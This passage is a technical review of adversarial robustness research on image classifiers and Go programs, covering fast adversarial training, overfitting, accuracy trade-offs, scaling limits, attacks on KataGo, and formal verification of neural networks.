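Ordinary training computes one gradient per batch, while PGD training with K steps computes K for the attack and one for the weights, so it takes about K + 1 times as much computation. Shafahi and colleagues reported that a CIFAR-10 network took 780 minutes to train ordinarily and 5,418 minutes, almost four days, with seven-step PGD training. An earlier team had used 128 graphics processors for adversarial training on ImageNet.

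Shafahi and colleagues avoided most of this computation by using each gradient calculation twice. Working backwards through a network to find the gradient for the weights also yields the gradient for the pixels, with almost no extra computation. Their "free" method uses these gradients to update the weights and the attack together. It trains on each batch m times in a row so that the attack can build up, and divides the number of passes through the data by m. With m = 8, training took 785 minutes. The resulting network kept about 46% accuracy under PGD, roughly the same as the PGD-trained network, and was a little over one point less accurate on clean images.

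Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, went back to one-step attacks but started each from a random point in the perturbation set. They also borrowed two general techniques for fast training, a learning rate that rises and then falls, and lower-precision arithmetic. With those techniques applied to every method, they obtained the following results on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255:

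| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12.4 |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12.2 |
| "Free", m = 8 | 78.4% | 46.2% | 20.9 |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 68.8 |

A shorter run of the random-start method reached 45% robust accuracy in six minutes. Mądry's original code took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware, but one-step attacks account for little of that difference. Seven-step PGD also reached 45%, in about 17 minutes, with the faster training techniques and a different network. Wong and colleagues consider their method as effective as PGD training. That is true when it is compared with the original published figure, but in their own PGD run the extra steps gained 4.6 points.

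Wong and colleagues confirmed that the robustness was real on small MNIST networks. They used an exact verification method to compute accuracy under any change of up to 0.1, which was 96.8% after one-step training and 96.7% after PGD training.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The 0.0% in the table comes from a failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. In one-step training, the model first gains some robustness to stronger attacks, then loses all of it within an epoch or two (an epoch is one pass through the training data). In a run by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, the collapse came around epoch 23. Accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so a developer who tracked only FGSM would have seen a sudden improvement.

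The collapse is easy to detect with a stronger attack. Wong and colleagues ran five-step PGD on a single training batch at the end of each epoch and stopped training when accuracy collapsed. This raised the final robust accuracy of the failed run from 0.0% to 38.9% but lowered clean accuracy by 14 points.

Wong and colleagues thought the random start prevented the collapse by making the attacks more varied. Without a random start, FGSM moves every pixel value by the full ε, so the network never trains on smaller changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by running PGD training with every change increased to the full ε. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for normal PGD training, so variety made no difference.

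They attribute the benefit of the random start to smaller changes in pixel values. After a random start, many pixel values end up less than ε from their original values, and the slope at the starting point predicts the loss better over shorter distances. One-step training without a random start did about as well when they reduced the step from 8/255 to 7/255 (45.4% against 45.6%, with early stopping in both cases). With the step size that Wong and colleagues recommend, the random start raised the largest workable ε from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero again.

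Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore targeted the curvature directly. They measured the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random nearby point. The cosine is 1 if the loss is linear there and about 0 if the two gradients are unrelated, and it fell sharply when the collapse occurred. Their method, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss when the two gradients point in different directions. It prevented the collapse at larger limits too, and brought one-step training close to ten-step PGD.

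Researchers are still working out what triggers the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that shortly beforehand, a few of the training attacks start to lower the loss instead of raising it, and that penalising those cases prevents the collapse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) links the collapse to the network losing features that several classes share, and distinguishes it from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy declines gradually. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the change made by a one-step attack to a backdoor trigger, a planted pattern that controls a network's output. Kurakin and colleagues had described a similar effect, which they called label leaking, ten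 years earlier.

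## Why adversarial training costs accuracy and misses new attacks, 2018–2026

Adversarial training usually makes a classifier less accurate on ordinary images. RobustBench lists a clean accuracy of 87.14% for the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry's group trained with PGD, compared with 94.78% for an ordinarily trained network. The PGD-trained network's accuracy falls to 44.04% under AutoAttack, so it still misclassifies most attacked images. Since 2018, researchers have tried to work out how much of this is unavoidable.

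### Robustness takes more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a CIFAR-10 network that resisted attacks on nearly all its training images but on only 47% of test images. Ordinary image classifiers rarely show such a large gap. Schmidt and colleagues suspected a shortage of data, and analysed a problem simple enough to treat mathematically. They made these assumptions:

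- There are two equally likely classes, labelled +1 and −1.
- Each input is a list of d numbers, which equals a fixed list θ times the label, plus independent Gaussian noise.
- The straight-line length of θ is about √d, so its entries are typically about 1 in size. The noise has a standard deviation σ of up to a constant times d^(1/4).
- The attacker can shift every number by at most ε.

One labelled example is then enough for ordinary accuracy. Multiplying it by its label gives the weights of a linear classifier that, with high probability, misclassifies at most 1% of new inputs. To keep the error that low under attack, a learner who averages examples needs a number proportional to ε²√d. (If ε is very small, below about d^(−1/4)/4, one example still suffices.)

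Suppose d is 10,000, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, and σ is 5. The weights learned from one example are the true values plus much larger noise. This noise mostly cancels when the classifier adds up 10,000 products. The score for the correct class averages 10,000 and typically varies by about 2,600, so mistakes are rare. But an attacker who shifts each of the 10,000 input values by 0.25 in the worst direction lowers the score by 0.25 times the sum of the weights' absolute values, or about 10,200, and the classifier is then right only about half the time.

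The noise in the weights adds nothing useful to the score, but an attacker can exploit it. Averaging 25 examples cuts the noise from 5 to 1, so the same attack lowers the score by only about 2,900. In general, averaging n examples divides the noise by √n. If σ grows like d^(1/4), the number of examples must grow like √d to keep the remaining noise constant.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can avoid this when θ is random and σ is at the top of its range. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, every algorithm produces a classifier with a robust error of about one half. The proof uses a single perturbation for each class, so the attacker doesn't need to know the classifier.

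The need for extra data depends on how the data is distributed, however. In a second model, where every input value is either +1 or −1, linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but rounding each value to the nearer of the two removes this requirement. On MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, Schmidt and colleagues found that a network with this rounding step needed significantly fewer training images to become robust.

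A theorem about two Gaussian clouds doesn't prove anything about photographs, but Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on different fractions of SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. As the training set grew, clean accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did. They suggested that CIFAR-10, with its 50,000 training images, might be too small for robust training.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

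In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a problem in which making a classifier robust must lower its accuracy on clean inputs, however many training examples it has.

The label is again +1 or −1. The first feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of the d other features is a noisy number with a mean of η times the label and a standard deviation of 1, where η is 3/√d. If d is 10,000, η is 0.03, and each of these weak features has the same sign as the label only about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is correct more than 99% of the time. Ordinary training therefore relies on the weak features.

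An attacker who can shift each feature by 2η, or 0.06, moves the centre of every weak feature from the correct side of zero to the wrong side. The first feature is 1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 barely changes it.

Any classifier with 99% clean accuracy is wrong on at most 1% of clean inputs. The first feature is wrong on 5% of them, and so conflicts with the weak features there. Even if all the classifier's mistakes fall among these conflicts, its prediction matches the first feature in at most one conflict out of five.

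The attack creates the same conflict in the 95% of inputs whose first feature is correct. These inputs are statistically indistinguishable from the clean conflicts of the opposite class, so the classifier again follows the first feature at most a fifth of the time. In the remaining 5%, every feature now points to the wrong class, and a classifier whose mistakes on clean inputs were all in conflicts gets these wrong. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%.

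For a first feature that is correct with probability p and a clean error rate of δ, the general bound is

robust accuracy ≤ δ × p/(1 − p).

At 96% clean accuracy, the limit on robust accuracy rises to 76%. A classifier that uses only the first feature gets 95% on both, so in this problem giving up four points of clean accuracy adds 76 points of robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, for one common type of linear classifier, adversarial training finds this first-feature solution, while ordinary training produces a classifier with robust accuracy below 1%.

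Their experiments on real images fit the pattern only partly. With very few training images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, probably because the attacks served as extra training data. This advantage disappeared as they added images, and adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on the full datasets. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved that in similar simple models extra data can widen the gap in clean error between robust and ordinary classifiers before narrowing it.

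### Whether real images force the trade-off

Among ordinary networks, the more accurate ones also tend to be less robust. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and fitted a curve relating their accuracy to the size of the ℓ∞ change an attack needed. By that curve, the change needed to fool a model with 80% accuracy is about a third as large as for a model with 60% accuracy. The comparison mixes different network designs, so it can't show that accuracy itself causes the weakness.

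Zhang and colleagues built the trade-off into the training objective in 2019. Their method, TRADES, minimises

loss on the clean image + β × (largest change in the network's output within the perturbation set).

In TRADES, a larger β puts more weight on keeping the output stable and less on classifying clean images correctly. RobustBench lists TRADES at 84.92% clean and 53.08% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy is about two points lower than that of Mądry's network of the same size, and its robust accuracy is about nine points higher.

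Yang and colleagues argued in 2020 that the trade-off isn't inherent in real image collections. They found that images with different labels were more than twice the usual perturbation limit apart. At that distance their perturbation sets don't overlap, so a classifier that is perfectly accurate and robust on those images can exist. No such classifier exists for the problem that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, because its classes overlap.

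The objection is a good one, but it concerns which classifiers exist, and training may not find them. Tsipras and colleagues had already noted that even where a perfect classifier exists, a network may get its high accuracy from brittle features and lose some of that accuracy when robust training removes them.

### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether photographs really contain such features. They call a pattern a non-robust feature if it helps to predict the label but a small change to the image can reverse it. Their main experiment had four steps:

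1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and pick another label at random, such as "cat".
2. Make a tiny adversarial change so that an ordinary network outputs "cat".
3. Store the altered image with the label "cat", though a person still sees a dog.
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

The new network scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. It should have scored about 10% if adversarial changes were meaningless noise. The adversarial change was the only reliable link between the images and their new labels, so it must have contained something also found in real cats.

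In a second experiment, the new label depended on the old one, so that every dog might be labelled a cat. The visible features were now consistently paired with the wrong label, but the network still reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On a restricted version of ImageNet, the first experiment gave 87.9% and the second 64.4%. Ordinary training data gave 95.3% on CIFAR-10 and 96.6% on the restricted ImageNet.

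Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt each training image to keep the features that an adversarially trained network used and make the others uninformative. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier with substantial robust accuracy. On this account, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy because it stops the network from using information that predicts the label.

The account also explains why attacks made for one network can fool another, since two networks trained on similar photographs will learn many of the same brittle patterns. Of five network designs, those that learned most from the relabelled images were also fooled most often by transferred attacks.

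Several researchers published objections. Goh pointed out that the adversarial changes might leak a little robust information about the new label. He measured the leak and found that it could account for only a small amount of the accuracy in the random version. The leak can't easily explain the second version, where the robust features mislead the network. Goh also showed that a robust feature mixed with useless noise would count as non-robust under the formal definition. Ilyas and colleagues accept that the definition has this gap, but reply that a network trained on such mixtures would not have classified real test images correctly.

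Nakkiran raised a more serious objection by constructing adversarial images that exploit no useful pattern. These images don't fool other networks, and a network trained on them learns nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues concede that adversarial inputs can have causes other than useful patterns. A network that used only robust features might therefore still be vulnerable to images like Nakkiran's.

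It is also unclear how alien these features are. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses experiments in which people guessed the label a computer would give to an adversarial image. For most of the images, they guessed correctly at well above chance.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that past a certain point in adversarial training, a network keeps improving on attacked training images while its robust accuracy on test images gets worse. They called this robust overfitting and saw it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and ImageNet, under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits. In ordinary deep learning, training long after a network fits its training images usually does little harm.

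Robust overfitting happens even with strong attacks, because the network is fitting the particular training images. This distinguishes it from catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse in one-step training.

The remedy is early stopping, which means saving the network when its robust accuracy on held-out images is highest. Rice and colleagues tried several standard methods of reducing overfitting, including penalties on the weights and altered copies of the training images, but none alone improved much on early stopping. Their entry on RobustBench has 53.42% robust accuracy, slightly more than TRADES. It uses a larger network, so the comparison is rough, but some of the apparent gain from TRADES over the 2017 result may be due to when training stopped.

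Overfitting of this sort may be avoidable in principle. Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) proved in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* that some large networks fit the attacked training images almost perfectly and still do well on new ones, if the data are clean enough and the classes well separated. They also found that some gap between training and test robustness is inevitable.

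### Unlabelled and synthetic images

Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, showed in theory and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that unlabelled images, which are cheaper to collect than labelled ones, can supply much of the extra data that robustness needs. They split the robust error into two parts. The first measures whether the network classifies clean images correctly, which requires labels. The second measures whether the network's answer stays the same when an attacker alters the image, which a developer can check without labels. The second term of TRADES also uses no label.

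The same year, Carmon and colleagues used an ordinary classifier to guess labels for additional images, then trained a robust network on these and the labelled ones. Their network has 59.53% robust accuracy on RobustBench, and its clean accuracy of 89.69% was also higher than that of earlier robust networks.

Later teams generated the extra images. Wang and colleagues (2023) made 50 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step, and reached 70.69%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used 300 million and reached 73.71%.

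| Training method | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES (Zhang and colleagues) | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| PGD with early stopping (Rice and colleagues) | None | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| Guessed labels (Carmon and colleagues) | Unlabelled | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Diffusion images (Wang and colleagues) | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
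| Scaled-up version (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The networks differ in size, and the TRADES figures use a slightly smaller limit than 8/255, but extra images clearly raised clean and robust accuracy together. This supports the prediction Schmidt and colleagues made from a toy model, as well as Yang's side of the argument about the trade-off. The best robust network's clean accuracy is now only about one percentage point below that of the ordinary network on the same leaderboard. However, the ordinary network was trained without synthetic images, and the best undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers are close to 100% accurate, so some loss of accuracy remains.

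### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether more of the same would eventually solve the problem. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million images, using generators of different quality, and fitted the resulting loss to a formula. With perfect synthetic images it is

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinitely many images. Worse generators raise both B and E.

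According to the formula, the previous record-holder, a network with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same amount of computation, then beat that record with 71.59% robust accuracy.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. Their record network needed somewhat more than 10²¹ operations. The estimate extrapolates over eight or nine orders of magnitude, so the date or the exact ceiling could easily be wrong, but the conclusion that scale alone is impractical doesn't depend on either.

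The researchers then examined whether the images explained the ceiling. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three team members and GPT-4 tried to classify the altered versions, and from the results the researchers judged 727 of them invalid. Some no longer showed any clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had produced a recognisable object of the wrong class, and most of the human classifiers gave the same wrong answer as the network.

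If people got all the other images right, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. That estimate is based on only three people, all of whom worked on the study. The result still shows a fault in the usual perturbation set. Changes within the 8/255 limit are supposed to leave a horse recognisable as a horse, but attacks on a strongly defended network sometimes don't. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, so those images don't account for most of the gap.

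In an April 2026 copy of the RobustBench table, the best known robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is still 73.71%. One entry adds a processing step to the 73.71% network after training and scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a more suitable attack reduces this to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's score. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best robust accuracy listed on RobustBench is 42.66%, with 75.22% clean accuracy. On ImageNet, the best robust accuracy in mid-2024 was just under 60%, at a smaller perturbation limit of 4/255.

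### Attacks outside the trained set

All these records assume that the attacker stays within the ℓ∞ limit used in training. A different kind of limit allows changes the network has never trained on. On CIFAR-10, for instance, an ℓ2 limit of 128/255 lets an attacker change a single pixel value by 16 times the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Changing every value by 8/255 stays within the ℓ∞ limit but exceeds the ℓ2 limit by a factor of more than three. Training against perturbations within one limit therefore leaves out some that the other allows.

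Developers can train a network on several kinds of attack. For each image, they can use whichever attack does the most damage or average the loss over all of them. Tramèr and Boneh tried both in 2019. Networks trained on several attack types were less robust to each type than networks trained only on that type, and they proved that some such trade-off is unavoidable in a simple statistical model. Each added attack type also requires more computation during training, and developers can include only the types that someone has already thought of.

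In 2019, Kang and colleagues studied attacks that the defender hadn't anticipated. They built attacks that add artificial fog or snow, or distort the image, with the details chosen to fool the network. Training against ℓ∞ changes gave uneven protection against these attacks, and the researchers argued that results under a single norm give too narrow a picture of robustness.

Some robustness does carry over between norms, and the design of the network affects how much. Singh, Croce and Hein trained ImageNet models only against ℓ∞ attacks. They found that replacing the first layer, which normally cuts the picture into separate patches, with a stack of convolutions improved resistance to unseen ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. (A convolution applies the same small filter all over the image.)

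*Auto-ART* (2026) reports that the MultiRobustBench benchmark tested 16 defended models against nine kinds of attack, each at 20 strengths, and that worst-case accuracy across all the attacks was below random guessing. This standard is harsh because an image counts as a failure if any of the 180 combinations succeeds, and the strongest attacks may be stronger than a defender would worry about. Dai and colleagues, who built the benchmark, have since proposed updating a model as new attack types appear, with a penalty that limits how far an attack can move the model's logits.

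### Go programs that lose to new versions of a known trick

Go is a clearer test than image recognition, where people can disagree about which changes should count as attacks. The rules of Go define every legal move and determine who wins. Go programs also play far better than any person, so weak general ability can't explain their losses.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) studied defences for KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program. Earlier researchers had trained a second program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo, and the adversary won 97% of their games. In its cyclic attack, the adversary leads KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group. KataGo misjudges the ring's safety until the adversary captures it. The adversary is otherwise so weak that amateurs beat it, and people can easily teach novices to avoid the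 trap.

As a defence, from December 2022 KataGo's developer started a small share of the program's self-play training games, at first 0.08%, from hand-made positions with cyclic groups. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained that adversary further against the defended program, using only 8% of the computation spent on the defence, and the adversary's win rate rose to as much as 92%. Its winning strategy was a slight variation on the old one. They also found an unrelated trick, the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't retake because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position.

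The second defence was closer to proper adversarial training. Over nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. With moderate search, each version of KataGo beat the adversary it had trained against more than 95% of the time and also beat all the earlier ones. But it was still vulnerable to the next adversary, and to another trained separately with less than 5% of the computation used to train KataGo.

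The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which compares distant parts of the board directly. Convolutional networks first process small neighbourhoods and then combine the results, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might be why the program misjudged large rings. The new program reached roughly the level of top human players, but a cyclic adversary beat it after the adversary was trained further. The original adversary, without further training, won 2.5% of games against it.

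How often the new attacks won depended on how many steps of search the defended program used for each move:

| Defence | New attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions (December 2023 version) | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions (December 2023 version) | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions (May 2024 version) | Larger cyclic group | 65,536 | 56% |
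| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained cyclic attack | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds of training | Final-round cyclic attack | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defences raised the computation needed for a successful attack, and the separately trained attack won only 4% of games once the program searched more. But 512 search steps is well above the 64 at which KataGo plays at a superhuman level, and the final-round adversary still won 42% of games when the program used 65,536 steps.

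The repeated success of cyclic attacks is more troubling than the win rates. The new versions differed in the size of the ring, its position or the shape of the stones inside it, which barely matters to a person. KataGo seems to have learned to handle the particular rings in its training games without learning the general rule that a ring can be surrounded and captured. A classifier that resists attacks on its training images but not on new ones fails in much the same way.

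Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation, so training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. In the nine-round experiment, however, finding new attacks for the collection took 18 times as much computation as training against them, though each attack still took far less than the whole defended program. They suggest looking for faster ways to generate varied attacks, training against a population of different opponents, or updating the program while an attacker is still probing it.

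## Proving robustness by bounding a network's outputs, 2017–2026

To certify an image, a developer must prove that no change in the perturbation set alters the network's answer. Let z_y be the logit of the correct label y and zᵢ the logit of another label. The network is robust on an image x if

z_y(x′) − zᵢ(x′) > 0 for every other label i and every x′ in S,

where S contains every version of x that the attacker may produce. A verifier is a program that tries to prove this. It doesn't need the exact minimum of the difference, because any lower bound above zero will do.

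### Exact checking

Most networks in this research alternate affine layers with ReLU layers. Affine layers, which include convolutions, compute weighted sums of their inputs, and ReLU layers apply relu(x) = max(x, 0) to each value. If it were known which ReLUs had positive inputs, the network would reduce to a linear formula whose minimum is easy to find. But 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 10⁹⁰.

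In 2017, Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, an exact verifier that extends a standard method for linear problems to ReLUs. They also proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every network.

No known verifier is fast on every network, and a test set from VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for verifiers, helps to show why. The test set turns logic puzzles into networks, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Each puzzle asks for true or false values that satisfy a list of clauses, such as "a or b or not c". If 1 means true and 0 means false, relu(c − a − b) is 1 when this clause fails and 0 when it holds. Another term, relu(a) − relu(2a − 1), rules out values between 0 and 1, because in that range it is zero only at the two ends. A small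 network can add up such terms so that its outputs reach a certain range only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly, and nobody knows how to write a program that can do that.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and real networks may be easier to check. Katz's team tested 45 networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, each with 300 ReLUs. The checks took from seconds to days, and some did not finish. The 2025 competition allowed about two minutes for each check.

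Tjeng and colleagues, also in 2017, rewrote the problem for mixed-integer solvers, which optimise linear formulas in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a ReLU's input x lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it. Its output h must satisfy

h ≥ 0, h ≥ x, h ≤ u × a, h ≤ x − l × (1 − a),

where a is either 0 or 1. Setting a to 1 forces h to equal x, and setting it to 0 forces h to be zero. The solver searches over the values of a. A ReLU whose input can't change sign needs no such variable, so good estimates of l and u can shorten the search enormously.

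### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest way to get those estimates is interval bound propagation (IBP), which Gowal and colleagues used to train networks in 2018. It works as follows:

1. Replace each pixel value with an interval that extends ε below and ε above it.
2. For each neuron in an affine layer, find the highest possible value by taking the upper end of every input with a positive weight and the lower end of every input with a negative weight. Do the reverse for the lowest possible value.
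3. Apply each ReLU to both ends of its interval.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the last layer.
5. Take the lowest possible logit of the correct label and subtract the highest possible logit of each other label. If every result is positive, the image has a certificate.

Suppose a neuron computes relu(x₁ − x₂), where x₁ is between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ is between 0.1 and 0.3. The difference is at least 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and at most 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. ReLU does not change positive values, so the output interval is [0.1, 0.5].

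That answer is exact because x₁ and x₂ vary independently. If two neurons carry the same value x, between 0.4 and 0.6, and a third subtracts one from the other, the true result is always 0. But IBP does not record that the two values are the same, so it computes 0.4 − 0.6 and 0.6 − 0.4 and returns [−0.2, 0.2]. The next layer multiplies this error by its own weights. After several layers of an ordinary network, the intervals are usually too wide to prove robustness.

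### Linear bounds and splitting

Wong and Kolter in 2017, and the designers of CROWN in 2018, kept track of these connections by bounding each neuron with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, set out both methods in the same notation. For a ReLU whose input can have either sign, the upper line joins the two ends of its graph:

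relu(x) ≤ λ(x − l), with λ = u/(u − l).

Wong and Kolter's lower line is λx. CROWN instead uses 0 if −l is at least u, and x otherwise. The verifier writes the final output in terms of the layer before it, replaces that layer's values with their own lines, and repeats this back to the pixels. It substitutes the pixels' ranges only at the end, so x − x cancels to 0.

The lines are still loose at the ReLUs. Suppose x lies between −1 and 3, and a network computes relu(x) − relu(x), which is always 0. IBP gives [−3, 3]. Wong and Kolter's lines, with λ = 0.75, are 0.75x + 0.75 and 0.75x, and their difference gives [−0.75, 0.75]. CROWN's lower line is x, which leaves less area between the two lines but gives a wider interval, [−1, 1], because the slopes no longer match. Any slope from 0 to 1 makes a valid lower line, and a later method, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to tighten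 the final bound.

Branch and bound removes the remaining looseness by splitting the problem into cases. In the example, both ReLUs equal x when x is at least 0, and both equal 0 when x is at most 0, so the difference is exactly 0 in each case. On a real network, the verifier computes bounds for each case, discards the cases it has proved and splits the rest again. It stops when no cases remain, when it finds a successful attack, or when it runs out of time. The verifier α,β-CROWN processes many cases in parallel on graphics processors. Its β part incorporates the assumptions of each split into the linear bounds. On smaller networks, it can also use a mixed-integer solver.

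### What current verifiers can handle

α,β-CROWN won VNN-COMP in both 2025 and 2026. Second place in 2026 went to a verifier that a two-person team produced in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The test networks vary greatly in size:

| Network | Parameters | Input values | Average time limit |
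|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 2 minutes |
| Small vision transformers (CIFAR-10) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| Residual networks (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 17 minutes |
| VGG-16 (ImageNet) | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The image generators are large, but only five input values can vary. Some of the VGG-16 problems let the attacker change only one pixel. The vision transformers are tiny because their designers made them shallow and narrow enough to verify.

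The difficulty of verifying a network also depends on how the network is written. One benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites a network into a larger one that computes the same function but is harder to verify.

Errors in a verifier can produce false certificates. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. It also includes problems with hidden attacks that ordinary searches struggle to find, so a verifier that claims to prove robustness on one of these probably has a bug. Rounding is a subtler problem, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic but computers round their results. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that an attack very close to the decision boundary may succeed in one piece of software and fail in another.

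### Training networks that a verifier can check

Adversarially trained networks resist attacks, but verifiers can almost never prove that they are robust. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with PGD at a perturbation limit of 2/255. The network kept 73.26% accuracy under AutoAttack, but a branch-and-bound verifier with up to ten minutes per image certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. At 8/255, the equivalent network had 41.62% robust accuracy, and the verifier certified none of the images.

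Certified training builds the bounds into the training loss. For each image, it computes the lowest logit the bounds allow for the correct label and the highest they allow for every other label, and updates the weights to reduce the loss on that combination. This can overestimate the worst-case loss, because there may be no real image that produces all those logits at once, whereas PGD training can underestimate it, because the attack may miss the worst change.

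The overestimate in interval bound propagation (IBP) limits what a network can learn. IBP multiplies the width of each interval by the absolute value of a weight, so training favours small weights to keep the intervals narrow. If two features in a deeper layer always rise and fall together, IBP still allows for one rising while the other falls, so training suppresses useful comparisons between them to guard against changes that no attacker could make.

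*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports clean accuracy of 67.49% at 2/255 and 48.51% at 8/255 for pure IBP training. De Palma's adversarially trained networks scored 88.23% and 78.16%. Any robust training reduces accuracy somewhat, but IBP reduces it by about 20 to 30 percentage points more than adversarial training does.

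### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Tighter bounds should reduce this waste. Jovanović and colleagues tested five kinds of bound, using each to train a network and then certify it. They measured each bound's tightness by plotting certified accuracy against ε for an ordinarily trained MNIST network and taking the area under the curve.

| Bounds | Tightness | Certified, MNIST at 0.3 | Certified, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
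|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox (IBP only at ReLUs whose input can have either sign) | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP (CROWN for the final bounds, IBP before) | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| Wong and Kolter | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | Out of memory |

The loosest bounds gave the best networks on both datasets. hBox is provably tighter than IBP, so on any given network it certifies every image that IBP certifies. The best possible network under hBox must therefore be at least as good as the best under IBP, but training evidently fails to find it.

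Jovanović and colleagues propose two reasons. The first is that some bounds jump when the weights change slightly. Suppose a network computes relu(x + w) + 1 for x between −1 and 1. When w is just below zero, CROWN uses 0 as the lower line, and the output's lower bound is 1. When w is just above zero, CROWN uses x + w instead, and the bound falls to about 0. The gradient does not reflect this jump, so a training step can make the bound much worse.

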